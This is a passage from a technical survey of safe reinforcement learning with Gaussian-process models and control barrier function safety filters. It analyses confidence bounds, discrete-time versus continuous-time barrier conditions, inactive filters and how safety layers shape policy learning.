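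This theorem can't justify k_δ = 2 at 95% confidence, because the square root is 2.8 for one state component even with B = 0 and no information gain.

The bound depends on four assumptions:

- The unknown function belongs to the space that the kernel defines.
- The designer knows an upper limit B on its norm. Data can show that B is too small, but can't prove that it is large enough.
- The noise is Gaussian, or at least has tails no heavier than Gaussian ones.
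- The kernel's settings, such as its length scale, stay fixed, and the GP keeps all its measurements.

The choice of kernel can greatly affect how often the intervals contain the true values. Tonini and colleagues fitted several kernels to the same data from a system with two state variables and a quadratic model error. With squared exponential kernels, the nominal 95% intervals contained only about 34% of the true values, although the mean predictions explained 91% of the variance. A rougher kernel, the Matérn-5/2, predicted less accurately, but its intervals contained 74.5% of the true values. Tonini and colleagues propose widening the intervals until they contain at least 95% of a held-out set. This corrects the average coverage on that set but does not turn a pointwise bound into a uniform one. The agent may also visit states that the set represents poorly.

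### What refitting does to the bound

The run-wide theorem assumes a single growing dataset, so it does not directly cover RL-CBF, which discards old measurements at each refit.

If the kernel stays fixed, the designer can repair the bound by treating each batch as a new dataset. With ten-second episodes, an hour of training has 360 batches, and each gets a failure probability of δ/360. In the example with two known functions, β for 1,000 measurements rises from 6.6 to 7.5. The bound now depends on the number of refits only through a logarithm. Lederer and colleagues instead kept δ fixed for each update, which is why their guarantee weakened so quickly.

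Refitting the kernel's settings is harder to allow for. If the length scale changes, so do the function space, the norm of d and the information gain, and the old value of B may no longer bound the norm. The designer would need a valid B for every setting the fitting procedure might choose.

Setting k_δ = 2 bounds the prediction error with certainty if measurements are exact and the norm of d is at most 2. With exact measurements, the error at every state s is at most σ(s) times the norm of d, because σ(s) is at least as large as the worst error for any function of norm 1. This remains true when the GP discards old data. However, Cheng and colleagues do not assume a limit on the norm of d, and the torque-dependent error in their pendulum task and the noise in their car task would break the bound anyway.

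### Random disturbances and the probability of leaving the safe set

A GP's error at a given state is the same on every visit until the model changes, but disturbances such as gusts of wind or random accelerations are new at each step. Even with a perfect model, the risk of leaving the safe set therefore grows with the length of the run. If the disturbances have no upper limit and can push the system out from any safe state with at least some fixed positive probability, the system will eventually leave, so it is more useful to ask how likely it is to do so within K steps.

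Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, answer it with a barrier condition on the expected next value:

E[h(x_{k+1})] ≥ (1 − η) h(x_k).

If h is never larger than M, the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps is at most

1 − (1 − η)^K h(x₀)/M.

The proof of this bound uses the quantity W_k = M − (1 − η)^{K−k} h(x_k). W_k is never negative, and the barrier condition ensures that its expected value never rises. By Ville's inequality, W_k therefore reaches M with probability at most W₀/M. If the system leaves the safe set, h becomes negative and W_k exceeds M, so the probability of leaving is also at most W₀/M.

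This bound ignores the size of the disturbances. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, use Freedman's inequality to take it into account. Suppose the next value of h has a standard deviation of at most S and never falls more than D below its expected value. The probability of leaving the safe set within K steps is then at most

(v/(λ + v))^{λ+v} e^λ, with λ = (1 − η)^K h(x₀)/D and v = KS²/D².

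A ten-second episode at 50 Hz has K = 500 steps. If h starts at its maximum of 1, with η = 0.001, S = 0.01 and D = 0.05, Ville's inequality gives a bound of 39% per episode and Freedman's inequality gives 4.5%. An hour of training has 360 such episodes, so neither bound is small enough for the whole run. If S is 0.005 instead, Freedman's inequality gives 0.013% per episode, and the union bound over all 360 episodes is 4.6%.

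The result is very sensitive to η. With η = 0.021, the value at 50 Hz that matches η = 0.1 at 10 Hz, (1 − η)^500 is about 0.00002 and both bounds are almost 100%. The system may still be quite safe. The bounds are this high because the barrier condition would allow the system to drift to the edge of the safe set, where a small disturbance could push it out.

For a concave barrier h, the average of h over the disturbances is lower than h at the average state, so a layer that checks h at the expected next state may not satisfy the condition on the expected value of h. The 2023 paper therefore adds a correction that depends on the barrier's curvature and the variance of the disturbance. The flat-sided barriers of RL-CBF don't need this correction. If the model is also uncertain, the total failure probability is at most the sum of the GP's δ and the exit probability.

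Some safety definitions for random systems apply to each time separately, not to the whole path. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) defines a controller's safety level as the lowest probability of being safe at any single time up to a horizon. This is the pointwise reading again, applied to times instead of states. For example, a cyclic motion that starts at a random point in its cycle and spends 5% of each cycle outside the safe set has a safety level of 95%, although every run of at least one full cycle contains a violation.

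### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Two of four recent GP-based methods use barrier functions. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) explores when its barrier filter can't find a safe action. *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling* (Gutierrez and Hoagg, 2025) updates a small GP every millisecond. The method of Vignola and colleagues doesn't use a barrier function. Neither does *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), which relies on a backup controller.

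| Method | Barrier function | What the guarantee covers | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodall and Belardinelli | No | A fixed number of steps, by a union bound | Ten simulated tasks |
| Vignola and colleagues | No | Expected cost of every training episode | Two simulated tasks with GPs, a real race car with neural networks |
| Capone and colleagues | Yes, continuous-time | The whole run, including exploration | Simulated cruise control and quadrotor |
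| Gutierrez and Hoagg | Yes, continuous-time | The whole run, with certainty if the assumptions hold | Simulated pendulum and ground robot |

Goodall and Belardinelli's method starts with a linear backup controller and a set of states that the system never leaves under that controller. At each decision, the GP predicts what would happen if the system took the policy's action once and then followed the backup controller for N steps. The prediction is an ellipsoid of likely states for each step. If all the ellipsoids lie in the safe region and the last lies in the backup controller's set, the system takes the policy's action. Otherwise the backup controller takes over.

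Each decision may fail with probability ε_t, and the theorem adds these probabilities over an episode. The main results table gives ε_t as 0.00001, but its guaranteed safety probability of 0.98 for a 200-step cart-pole episode corresponds to 0.0001. At that value, the summed failure probability reaches 1 after 10,000 steps, or 50 episodes, and the union bound no longer guarantees anything. Goodall and Belardinelli also suggest shrinking ε_t over time so that the sum stays finite however long the run lasts. If the total failure probability is set at 5%, their formula would raise the multiplier to about 7.3 after 180,000 steps.

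Even within a single decision, the method sizes each ellipsoid for a failure probability of ε_t at one predicted step, but the theorem requires the entire recovery to succeed with probability 1 − ε_t. Covering a 100-step recovery with a union bound would require much larger ellipsoids.

By the end of training, the shielded agent was safe in all evaluations, with five random seeds per task. It committed some safety violations early in training, before the GP was well calibrated. The algorithm keeps refitting the kernel's settings as it learns. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 observed variables, the shield overrode the policy at every step. The robot stayed upright and collected the full reward for survival, but did not learn to hop. Choosing an action was also slow. On cart-pole with 1,000 data points, it took 0.75 s with a five-step recovery and 6.5 s with a 100-step recovery,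 while a 50 Hz controller has 0.02 s per action.

Vignola and colleagues use a GP bound that holds over the whole training run, so their guarantee does not weaken with the number of episodes. They draw M possible dynamics functions from the GP's prior and accept a policy only if its expected cost stays below a tightened limit under all of them. With enough samples, at least one is likely to be close to the true dynamics, so with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the true expected cost stays within its limit in every episode.

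A limit on expected cost is weaker than a barrier condition, because individual episodes can exceed it. If the cost counts unsafe steps and its limit is c, the probability of any unsafe step in an episode is at most c. For these bounds to add up to less than 5% over 360 episodes, c would have to be about 0.00014. Vignola and colleagues leave guarantees for individual states to future work.

The required number of samples can also be enormous. With two state variables, B = 5 and δ = 0.05, their formula gives more than 200 billion. They report that far fewer are enough in practice, but the guarantee does not cover those smaller numbers. In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, the method met its cost limit at every iteration over five seeds, while a version that used only the GP's mean did not. On a remote-controlled race car running at 60 Hz, they replaced the GP with an ensemble of neural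 networks, which the GP theorem does not cover, and started from a dataset of real drives. Over three seeds, the car improved on its initial policy and stayed within the limit on kinetic energy lost in collisions.

Capone and colleagues need a valid barrier, but no backup controller or initial model. Like Lederer and colleagues, they use a GP whose predictions are affine in the action. The filter requires the lowest plausible value of ḣ, the rate of change of h, to satisfy the barrier condition with some margin. If no action meets this requirement, the controller applies the one with the highest plausible ḣ, measures the result and updates the GP. If that value is high only because the model is uncertain, trying the action reduces the uncertainty.

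The theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the system stays safe throughout, with a limited number of exploratory measurements. At every state, some action must satisfy the true barrier condition with a margin ε. All the measurements must also fit into the time before the system could reach the boundary, so the time step must be short. The paper prints this condition as a lower limit on the time step, but the argument requires an upper limit. For example, with β = 7, a total information gain of 20, ε = 0.5 and a noise level of 0.1, the theorem allows for about 27,000 measurements. If the state can move at 10 units per second and the other constants are 1, the time step can be at most about 2 microseconds.

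In their main simulations, Capone and colleagues sampled every 10 microseconds. The filter could find safe actions without further exploration after about six seconds of cruise control and two seconds of quadrotor flight, and neither system left its safe set. They also ran 100 simulations from different starting states at several sampling rates. Failures became common at low rates, though less common than with random exploratory actions. Before each simulation, the method fitted the kernel's settings to ten data points, so the assumed norm bound has little support.

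Gutierrez and Hoagg avoid the failure probability altogether. They assume a known limit b on the norm of the unknown function and a known limit on the noise. With p data points and the noise limit as the GP's noise setting, the prediction error in each component is then at most

σ(x) √(b² − yᵀ(K + ρ²I)⁻¹y + p),

where y contains the measurements, K is the kernel matrix and ρ is the noise limit. This holds for any dataset, so the method can discard old measurements without weakening the guarantee. It keeps 100 points, half of them for accuracy near the current state and half for the rest of the state space.

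The guarantee requires a wide initial margin. In the pendulum simulation, the bound starts at about 1,005 rad/s², roughly 32 times the acceleration that the task controller's largest torque can produce. The safety filter has no torque limit, so it can still find an action. When Gutierrez and Hoagg kept this initial bound throughout, the pendulum stayed safe but could not follow its target near the edge of the safe region. When they updated the bound every millisecond, it followed the target closely. Neither simulation includes a learning agent. The safety theorem also assumes an action that changes continuously, but the simulated controller held each action for a millisecond.

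## When can a continuous-time barrier filter be used in a discrete training loop?

Many training loops filter actions with the continuous-time barrier condition, ḣ ≥ −αh, although their agents act only at discrete steps. Because the action u usually enters ḣ linearly, the condition has the form a·u ≥ b even when the barrier is curved. With one constraint and no actuator limits, the nearest allowed action has a closed-form solution:

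u_exec = u_prop if a·u_prop ≥ b, and otherwise u_prop + a(b − a·u_prop)/‖a‖².

This is the same kind of projection that Dalal and colleagues use in their layer. It takes only a few arithmetic operations, whereas the discrete-time condition usually needs a solver.

Speed matters because training runs are large. In *HULK*, Dang, Flores Alvarez and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to carry heavy loads in 32,768 parallel simulations, and the run they report for one policy contained about 12 billion decisions. According to Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, calling a solver for every action is too slow at this scale, especially on graphics processors. They derive closed-form solutions for any number of constraints, with a separate formula for each set of constraints that can be active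 together. Because ten constraints can have up to 1,024 such sets, their method uses a solver to find the right set, then reuses that set's formula until a simple test shows that the set has changed.

### The CBF-RL theorem

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-developed argument for using the continuous-time condition in training. The method filters the agent's actions during training and adds a reward term that penalizes proposed actions the filter changes. The trained policy then runs without the filter.

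The theorem covers a single integrator, a system whose action is its velocity: q̇ = v, where q is the position. The filter requires

∇h(q)·v ≥ −αh(q).

If the agent keeps this velocity for a time Δt, its next position is q + Δt v. A first-order expansion gives

h(q + Δt v) = h(q) + Δt ∇h(q)·v + linearization error.

Inserting the filter's condition leads to Lemma 1 of the paper:

h(next) ≥ (1 − αΔt) h(q) − |linearization error|.

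This is the discrete-time barrier condition with η = αΔt, apart from the error. Let μ(Δt) be the largest error anywhere in the region where the agent moves. Adding up the errors over many steps as a geometric series gives Theorem 1:

h(q_k) ≥ (1 − αΔt)^k h(q_0) − μ(Δt)/(αΔt).

The last term has the same form as ε_max/η in the enlarged safe set of RL-CBF and arises in the same way. For a smooth barrier, μ shrinks faster than Δt, so the error term goes to zero as the steps get shorter.

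The theorem assumes that αΔt is at most 1 and that the agent stays within some bounded region, which may be larger than the safe set. It also assumes a Lipschitz controller, a condition an exploring agent does not meet. This last assumption is easy to drop because the proof works one step at a time. A limit on the agent's speed is enough to bound the error for any sequence of filtered actions, including random ones.

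Yang and colleagues conclude that continuous-time tools can be applied directly in reinforcement learning environments with time steps of about 0.01 s or less. But the theorem includes no specific step length, and how short Δt must be depends on the agent's speed, α, and the curvature of the barrier.

### How large the error term gets

The error is harmless for the barrier h = ‖q − p‖ − r, where p is the centre of one round obstacle and r is the smallest allowed distance from p. Because h is convex, it never lies below its linear approximation. The true next value of h is therefore at least as large as the filter's estimate, and the discrete-time condition holds exactly for any Δt up to 1/α. The agent moves in a straight line during the step, so the same argument applies at every moment between decisions. The theorem still subtracts an error term because it uses the error's absolute value,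 not its sign.

Staying inside a disc is the opposite case. For a disc of radius R centred at the origin, take

h = (R² − ‖q‖²)/(2R),

which is close to the distance from the edge when the agent is near it. Moving at speed v for one step makes h smaller than the linear estimate by exactly v²Δt²/(2R), so the error term is

v²Δt/(2Rα).

For an agent moving along the edge, the error arises because the filter detects no outward motion, but a straight step along a tangent ends slightly outside the circle. Once the agent is outside, the filter pushes it inwards at a speed proportional to the violation. These effects balance when h = −v²Δt/(2Rα), so an agent that keeps trying to circle at the edge ends up that far outside. With R = 1 m and α = 1 per second, the error terms are as follows.

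| Time between filter updates | Speed 1 m/s | Speed 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 s | 0.0025 m | 0.01 m |
| 0.01 s | 0.005 m | 0.02 m |
| 0.02 s | 0.01 m | 0.04 m |
| 0.1 s | 0.05 m | 0.2 m |

With a 0.01 s time step and moderate speeds, Yang and colleagues' conclusion is reasonable for this barrier, because the designer can shrink the disc by the error term and lose only a few millimetres. But the error grows with the square of the speed, so a fast machine may need a much shorter step or a wider margin.

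Some barriers don't meet the theorem's conditions at any step length. In the navigation task that Yang and colleagues use for most of their tests, an agent has to reach a goal in a square arena with several obstacles. To keep a single constraint, they define h as the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall. The theorem requires a smooth barrier, but h has a kink wherever two obstacles or walls tie for nearest.

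Suppose the agent is in a corner and the policy pushes towards both walls at 1 m/s, with α = 5 per second. The filter restricts only the motion towards the nearer wall, so the agent approaches the other at full speed until that one is nearer and the filter switches to it. The agent passes through both limits as this alternation repeats. If nothing stopped it, it would settle about 0.2 m beyond each limit, where the filter's inward push on one axis matches the policy's outward push on the other. In general this distance is v/α, where v is the policy's speed towards each wall. A shorter time step makes the alternation faster but doesn't fix the problem. Enforcing each wall as a separate constraint does, using the formulas for several constraints.

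### What the navigation tests found

The reward term in CBF-RL has two parts. The first penalizes a proposed velocity that violates the barrier condition, in proportion to the shortfall. The second falls from 0 towards −1 as the filter's correction grows. To separate the effects of the filter and the reward, Yang and colleagues trained four versions of the agent for 1,500 steps in 4,096 parallel environments and tested them in 1,000 random environments. The table gives the share of tests in which the agent reached its goal.

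| Used in training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Reward term only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the agent trained with only the filter did worse than an agent trained without one. It had evidently come to depend on the filter's corrections.

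The table is much weaker evidence that the filter improves the final policy. Without a filter at test time, training with both parts beat training with the reward term alone by 0.8 percentage points, or 8 environments in 1,000, which could easily be chance. The gap widened to 91.7% with both parts and 87.6% with the reward term alone when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the agent's velocity, with a standard deviation of 20% of its top speed. They report no repeated training runs, so some of that gap may come from luck in training.

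Even with the filter on, about ten tests in 1,000 failed. Yang and colleagues describe failures as collisions, although an agent can also run out of time. The arena has corners and gaps where the nearest-distance barrier is unreliable, so collisions are less surprising there than they would be for a single integrator with one round obstacle.

CBF-RL performed much worse when Chauhan and Garg (2026) re-implemented it in *BarrierFormer* for systems that are not single integrators. They ran 96 test episodes per system with a control step of 0.03 s and the filter on. The agent avoided all collisions in 67.7% of episodes with a double integrator (a mass under acceleration control), 56.3% with a car model and 88.5% with a simulated Crazyflie quadrotor. *BarrierFormer* proposes a competing method, so its CBF-RL baseline may not have been ideally tuned.

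The step length is probably not the main cause. For the double integrator, Chauhan and Garg's barrier combines squared distance with approach speed. A head-on approach at 1 unit per second reaches the barrier's limit when only 0.14 units remain before the minimum distance. The largest acceleration along each axis is 1, so stopping requires a distance of 0.5 units. The actuators therefore can't enforce this barrier at that speed, even with a shorter control step.

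### Which clock the humanoid experiments use

Yang and colleagues also trained walking policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and transferred them to hardware without a filter. The robot had to avoid obstacles in one task, even when its velocity command pointed straight at them, and climb stairs without catching its toes in the other. With no view of the terrain, it climbed wooden stairs 0.14 m high and several outdoor staircases. It also climbed steps 0.3 m high, but stumbled on them when using a policy trained without the barrier changes. The stair training also changed the reward for lifting the feet and penalized the force on the swinging foot, so the barrier may not explain the whole difference. Yang and colleagues describe individual runs and give no success rates for the hardware.

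The policy runs at 50 Hz, or one decision every 0.02 s, but the paper gives Δt = 0.005 s for the simulation, so the simulator takes four physics steps per decision. In the theorem, Δt is how long the agent keeps one filtered velocity. If the filter acts once per decision, Δt is 0.02 s, twice the 0.01 s that Yang and colleagues consider small enough, and the error term is four times as large as it would be at 0.005 s.

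For these two tasks, however, the error term is harmless at either update rate because of the barriers' shapes. Yang and colleagues model the obstacles as cylinders, which gives a convex barrier, and the next stair as a flat plane, which gives a linear one.

The single-integrator assumption is a bigger problem. The policy sends position targets to 12 leg joints, and the robot's velocity depends on how it steps. Suppose this velocity lags behind the filtered command with a time constant T. Solving the equation of motion shows that a robot starting from rest and walking as fast as the filter allows stays within the limit only if αT ≤ 1/4. With α = 5 per second and T = 0.2 s, a robot that starts 0.3 m from the limit overshoots it by 5 cm, however often the filter runs.

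Dang and colleagues, who adapted CBF-RL for *HULK*, say that their filter has no such guarantee. Their barrier measures how far the capture point is outside the area covered by the feet and the expected next footsteps. The capture point is the place on the ground where the robot would need support to come to a stop. The filter adjusts the leg joint targets with an approximate gradient that ignores the effect of the robot's velocity. Except for very small movements, it also caps each correction at 30% of the proposed joint movement, so at least 70% of a movement straight towards the barrier's limit gets through.

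The filter and its reward term still seem useful for training. In simulated push tests, the capture point's average maximum excursion beyond the feet fell from 0.251 m to 0.162 m, and the largest push the robot survived in every direction rose from 110 N to 130 N.

### Where the filter goes inactive

The closed-form solution divides by ‖a‖², where a measures how strongly the action affects ḣ. The vector a always has length 1 for a single integrator with a distance barrier, but it can be zero for other systems. When it is zero, the action drops out of the condition, and the filter has no basis for correcting it. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Brunke, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can cause violations even at very high control rates. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by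 Incorrect Relative Degree Assumptions* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2025) analyses the problem more generally.

One of their examples is a mass with position x, velocity v and acceleration u, where u must be between −2 and 2. The barrier is an ellipse in position and velocity:

h = 1 − x² − 2v², so ḣ = −2xv − 4vu.

At v = 0 the action has no effect on ḣ, because a small change in a velocity of zero hardly changes v². Now put the mass at rest at the left edge of the safe set, x = −1. Both h and ḣ are zero whatever the action, so the filter lets every action through. After a step of length Δt, however,

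h(next) = uΔt² − u²Δt²(2 + Δt²/4).

Only actions between 0 and about 0.5 keep h from becoming negative. If the policy proposes −1, the mass leaves the safe set, and h falls to about −3Δt². A shorter step makes this first violation smaller but never removes it. The mass also leaves the set if it accelerates inwards at more than about 0.5, because the ellipse allows almost no speed near its tip.

The filter's next corrections cause the chattering, a rapid switching between very different actions. With α = 2 per second, and the mass near the edge and drifting outwards, the filter requires

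u ≥ 0.5 + |h|/(2|v|)

once h is negative. At 100 Hz, the action jumps from −1 to about 0.5, stays there for two steps until the velocity is back near zero, and returns to −1. Each cycle takes the mass slightly further out. As |h| grows, so does the required action. At h = −0.01 and v = −0.001 it is 5.5, far beyond the actuator limit of 2. If the mass is instead moving back at the same speed, the filter requires an acceleration of −4.5 or less, which would stop its return. This happens because near v = 0 a change in velocity affects ḣ only weakly, and slowing down is the only way the action can raise h.

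In the 2024 simulation, Brunke and colleagues used a similar linear model, fitted to quadrotor data, and a control step of 0.001 s. The policy's output was always −0.1, but the filtered action swung between −3.20 and 2.04, and the system left the safe set. They saw the same pattern on a real Crazyflie quadrotor whose filter was meant to stop it from descending to the floor. The policy commanded 5% less thrust than the quadrotor needed to hover. The filter's corrections ranged from 14% below hover thrust to 37% above it, and the quadrotor left its safe set.

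A discrete-time layer with an exact one-step model would have blocked the bad action in the first example, because it checks h(next) and allows only actions between 0 and 0.5 there. The drawback is that its constraint is quadratic in the action.

The problem is common because compact safe sets with smooth barriers almost always contain such states. In *Continuity and Boundedness of Minimum-Norm CBF-Safe Controllers*, Alyaseen, Atanasov and Cortés (2023) say that the usual assumption of a uniform relative degree is limiting, and give an example in which the smallest safe action grows without bound. In the 2025 paper, Brunke and colleagues extend the argument of Alyaseen et al. to every level set of h, for systems on which the action always acts in the same directions.

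For example, an action on a mass directly changes its velocity but not its position. A compact safe set has a leftmost position, which is reached at a state on its edge. The gradient of h at that state points purely along the position axis, so the action does not affect ḣ there. Barriers with a constant gradient, such as those of RL-CBF, can avoid this, but it takes several of them to bound a compact set.

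### Ways to keep the filter active

Brunke and colleagues tested three remedies in 2024, the first of which adds a backup controller. The filter minimizes the distance to the policy's action plus a weighted distance to the backup action, and the weight r/‖a‖² grows as the action loses its effect on h. With r = 1 and ‖a‖ = 0.1, the backup action counts 100 times as much as the policy's. When ‖a‖ falls below a tiny threshold, the filter uses only the backup action. This prevented violations in the simulation and on the quadrotor, where it also cut the swings in thrust to about 2% of the quadrotor's weight.

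This remedy can prevent an agent from exploring during training. With the elliptical barrier, *a* equals zero whenever the mass is at rest, even in the middle of the safe set. If the backup action is zero acceleration, as in these tests, a mass that starts at rest will never move.

The second remedy rotates or shifts the safe set so that the filter is inactive only where the policy is known to be safe. This worked in both tests, but a policy that is still learning has no region where it is known to be safe. The third remedy replaces the ellipse with several flat-sided constraints, each of which the action can always influence. With five of these constraints, the quadrotor briefly left the new, smaller safe set but stayed inside the original one.

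The 2025 paper extends the idea of several barriers by replacing the single ellipse with the overlap of two larger ones, centred at velocities of −1.27 and 1.33. Each barrier is inactive only at its own central velocity, so at least one always restricts the action. The overlap is almost as large as the original set. At zero velocity, it covers positions from about −0.96 to 0.99 instead of −1 to 1. The two constraints must also leave at least one allowed action at every state, so Brunke and colleagues sample candidate barriers and keep the valid pair with the largest overlap.

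In simulation at 10,000 Hz, a single barrier led to chattering and violations, while two barriers kept the mass safe without chattering. Two barriers also worked on a real quadrotor at 60 Hz, where a single barrier failed.

### A bound on the control step

Keeping the filter active does not by itself make held actions safe. Brunke and colleagues therefore derive a longest allowed control step, using the same kind of argument as Bahati and colleagues. They tighten each barrier by a small amount d and ask how far the state may move before the held action becomes too outdated. If α is the barrier's decay rate, M bounds ‖a‖, and L_π is the Lipschitz constant of the controller including the filter, the state may move at most

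e_max = αd/(L_π M).

The state's speed is at most some value s, and L bounds how quickly the dynamics change with the state. The control step must then satisfy

Δt ≤ (1/L) ln(1 + L e_max/s).

For the mass, L = 1, M ≈ 1 and s ≈ 2.7. With α = 2 and d = 0.05, a controller with L_π = 2 can run at 55 Hz, but one with L_π = 100 must run at about 2,700 Hz. Chattering makes L_π so large that Brunke and colleagues found no workable tightening for the single barrier.

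At 10,000 Hz, tightenings of 0.0002 and 0.0007 were enough for the pair of barriers. At 100 Hz they would have to be about 100 times as large, which left the optimization problem with no solution at some states. Without the tightening, the simulation at 100 Hz looked almost the same as before, so the bound is probably very conservative, but it no longer provides any guarantee at that rate.

Like the bound of Bahati and colleagues, this bound is hard to use during training because it depends on L_π. The margins of Breeden and colleagues do not depend on L_π, so they suit a filter that has to work from the first random action.

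## How does the safety layer change what the agent learns?

A safety layer that is active from the first random action also changes the agent's training data. When the layer corrects an action, the learning algorithm could record either the action the policy proposed or the one that was executed. The reward and next state result from the executed action, but the learning update changes the policy, which proposed a different action.

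### Which action the learner should store

The dynamics model needs the executed action, because a residual measures how the system responded to the action it received. The policy may need the proposed action. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore keeps separate records of executed actions for the model and proposed actions for the policy.

On-policy algorithms, such as TRPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), learn only from data produced by the current policy. They make an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. This update depends on the gradient of the action's log-probability and is correct only if the policy drew that action. On-policy algorithms therefore have to store the action the policy proposed, even if the safety layer changed it.

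In the earlier example, the policy proposes a torque of 5 near the edge of the safe region, and the layer changes it to −7. Suppose the policy draws torques from a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. For a torque a, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mean is then a − 5, which lies between −1 and 1 for about two thirds of draws. For a stored action of −7, the gradient is −12. If the result was worse than expected, the update would push the mean strongly upwards, towards even less safe torques.

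The learner can't easily correct for this by using the probability of the executed action, because the layer moves many unsafe proposals to the edge of the allowed set. The distribution of executed actions therefore has a spike there and usually has no simple formula. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad showed in 2020 that the gradient estimate stays unbiased if the learner uses the log-probability of the proposal. Treating the layer as part of the environment therefore resolves Cheng's objection to compensating control, that the policy alone did not generate the data.

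Off-policy algorithms, such as DDPG and SAC, can learn from actions that another controller chose. They train a critic, a network Q(s, a) that estimates the future reward after action a in state s, and adjust the policy towards actions the critic rates highly. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2025) explains that these algorithms can store either the action the policy proposed or the action executed after the safety layer. The critic learns how well each proposal works with the layer present if it trains on proposed actions, and how the system itself responds if it trains on executed ones.

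The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic on executed actions, because otherwise the critic credits outcomes to actions that the system never received. This is reasonable for off-policy learning, but storing the agent's proposed actions instead is not a mistake if the safety layer stays in place.

The rest of the algorithm has to match the choice of which action trains the critic. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* stores both the proposed and executed actions and trains the critic on the executed one. To estimate the value of the next state, the method samples a new proposal, filters it, and uses the critic to evaluate the filtered action. Without this filtering, the estimate could rely on the critic's values for unsafe actions, which it was not trained on.

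Storing executed actions is also useful for off-policy algorithms when the safety layer uses a GP. These algorithms reuse old transitions, but the layer changes whenever the GP is refitted. For example, the layer might change a proposed torque of 5 to −7 before a refit and to −4 afterward. The stored outcome of proposing 5 would then be out of date, but the outcome of executing −7 would still be valid because the pendulum has not changed.

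### When many proposals lead to one action

In the pendulum example, the layer changes every proposed torque above −7 to −7. Proposals of −6 and 15 therefore lead to the same next state and reward, so nothing in the data steers the policy toward −6, although −6 needs far less correction. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2026).

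They compare two ways of including the layer in learning. If it belongs to the environment, an accurate critic assigns the same value to all the aliased proposals, and its slope there is zero. If it belongs to the policy, the algorithm differentiates through the layer and the problem appears in the derivative. For a single constraint a·u ≥ b, the closed-form correction gives

∂u_exec/∂u_prop = I − aaᵀ/‖a‖².

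This matrix removes the gradient's component along a. While the layer is active, a robot arm with seven torques loses one of seven gradient directions, but a pendulum with one torque loses the whole gradient.

In principle, both arrangements can achieve the same best return. For advantage actor-critic (A2C), an on-policy algorithm that estimates the values of states rather than actions, even the updates are identical. The difference matters for deterministic policies. A critic is rarely accurate enough to be perfectly flat, so it usually keeps some slope, whereas the zero in the safety layer's derivative is exact.

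Markgraf and colleagues compared treating the safety layer as part of the environment with differentiating through it. They used TD3, an improved version of DDPG, on four simulated tasks with seven training runs each. Treating the layer as part of the environment worked clearly better on three tasks and about equally well on the pendulum. Several runs that differentiated through the layer did not converge.

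A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each correction:

r_new = r − w‖a_prop − a_exec‖².

With the penalty, −6 is better than 15. The critic also passes the penalty back to earlier decisions, so the policy can learn to avoid states where it would need a correction. The penalty doesn't fully solve the problem for a policy that contains the layer, because the gradient is still multiplied by the layer's zero derivative. Such a policy needs a separate loss on its proposals, or a second critic that estimates future penalties from the proposed action. With these additions, differentiating through the layer matched or beat the alternative, but took 3 to 12 times as much computation.

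In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) also found that penalizing interventions improved training on a pendulum and a quadrotor. In their tests, replacing an unsafe action with the nearest safe one worked less well on average than replacing it with some other safe action.

The penalty also changes the task. In Markgraf and colleagues' navigation task, the shortest path runs close to obstacles, and adding a penalty made A2C perform slightly worse. In their pendulum task, setting the weight w too high considerably reduced TD3's return.

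### Differentiating through a robust barrier layer

Emam and colleagues built a differentiable layer to overcome what they saw as weaknesses of RL-CBF. It uses a continuous-time barrier condition and models the system as

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u + d(x),

where GPs estimate the unknown disturbance d. As in RL-CBF, the layer allows for an error of k standard deviations in each state component, and the barrier condition must hold for the worst disturbance in this range:

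∇h·(f + gu) + min over d of ∇h·d ≥ −α(h).

This lets a quadratic program handle round obstacles, but with k = 2 the confidence bound is still only pointwise.

In each soft actor-critic (SAC) update, the policy outputs an action, the quadratic program corrects it, and the critic estimates the value of the corrected action. The gradient passes from the critic back through the quadratic program to the policy. This requires the derivative of the program's solution, which is found by differentiating the optimality conditions and solving one more linear system. A model-based version also uses the Gaussian processes (GPs) to generate short artificial trajectories as extra training data.

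Emam and colleagues compared both versions with two baselines over ten random seeds. The first baseline combined SAC with the same safety layer but did not differentiate through it. The second added RL-CBF's correction network. Neither used RL-CBF's discrete-time barrier, so the experiment tests only one part of RL-CBF.

In the first task, a wheeled robot had to reach a goal among round obstacles. All four methods learned the task, and the model-based version learned it fastest. Differentiating through the layer had little effect on its own. In the second task, a variant of the car-following task, both new versions learned much faster than the baselines, and the baseline without the correction network failed to learn a useful policy in several runs.

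The car-following result is more likely due to what the critic rates than to the gradient through the layer. In the new versions, the critic rates the executed acceleration, which determines both the reward and the car's motion. It therefore doesn't also have to learn the layer's sudden braking and accelerating, which Emam and colleagues identify as the main difficulty for the baselines. The gradient probably doesn't explain the result, since the controlled car has only one action and the derivative is therefore close to zero whenever a constraint is active.

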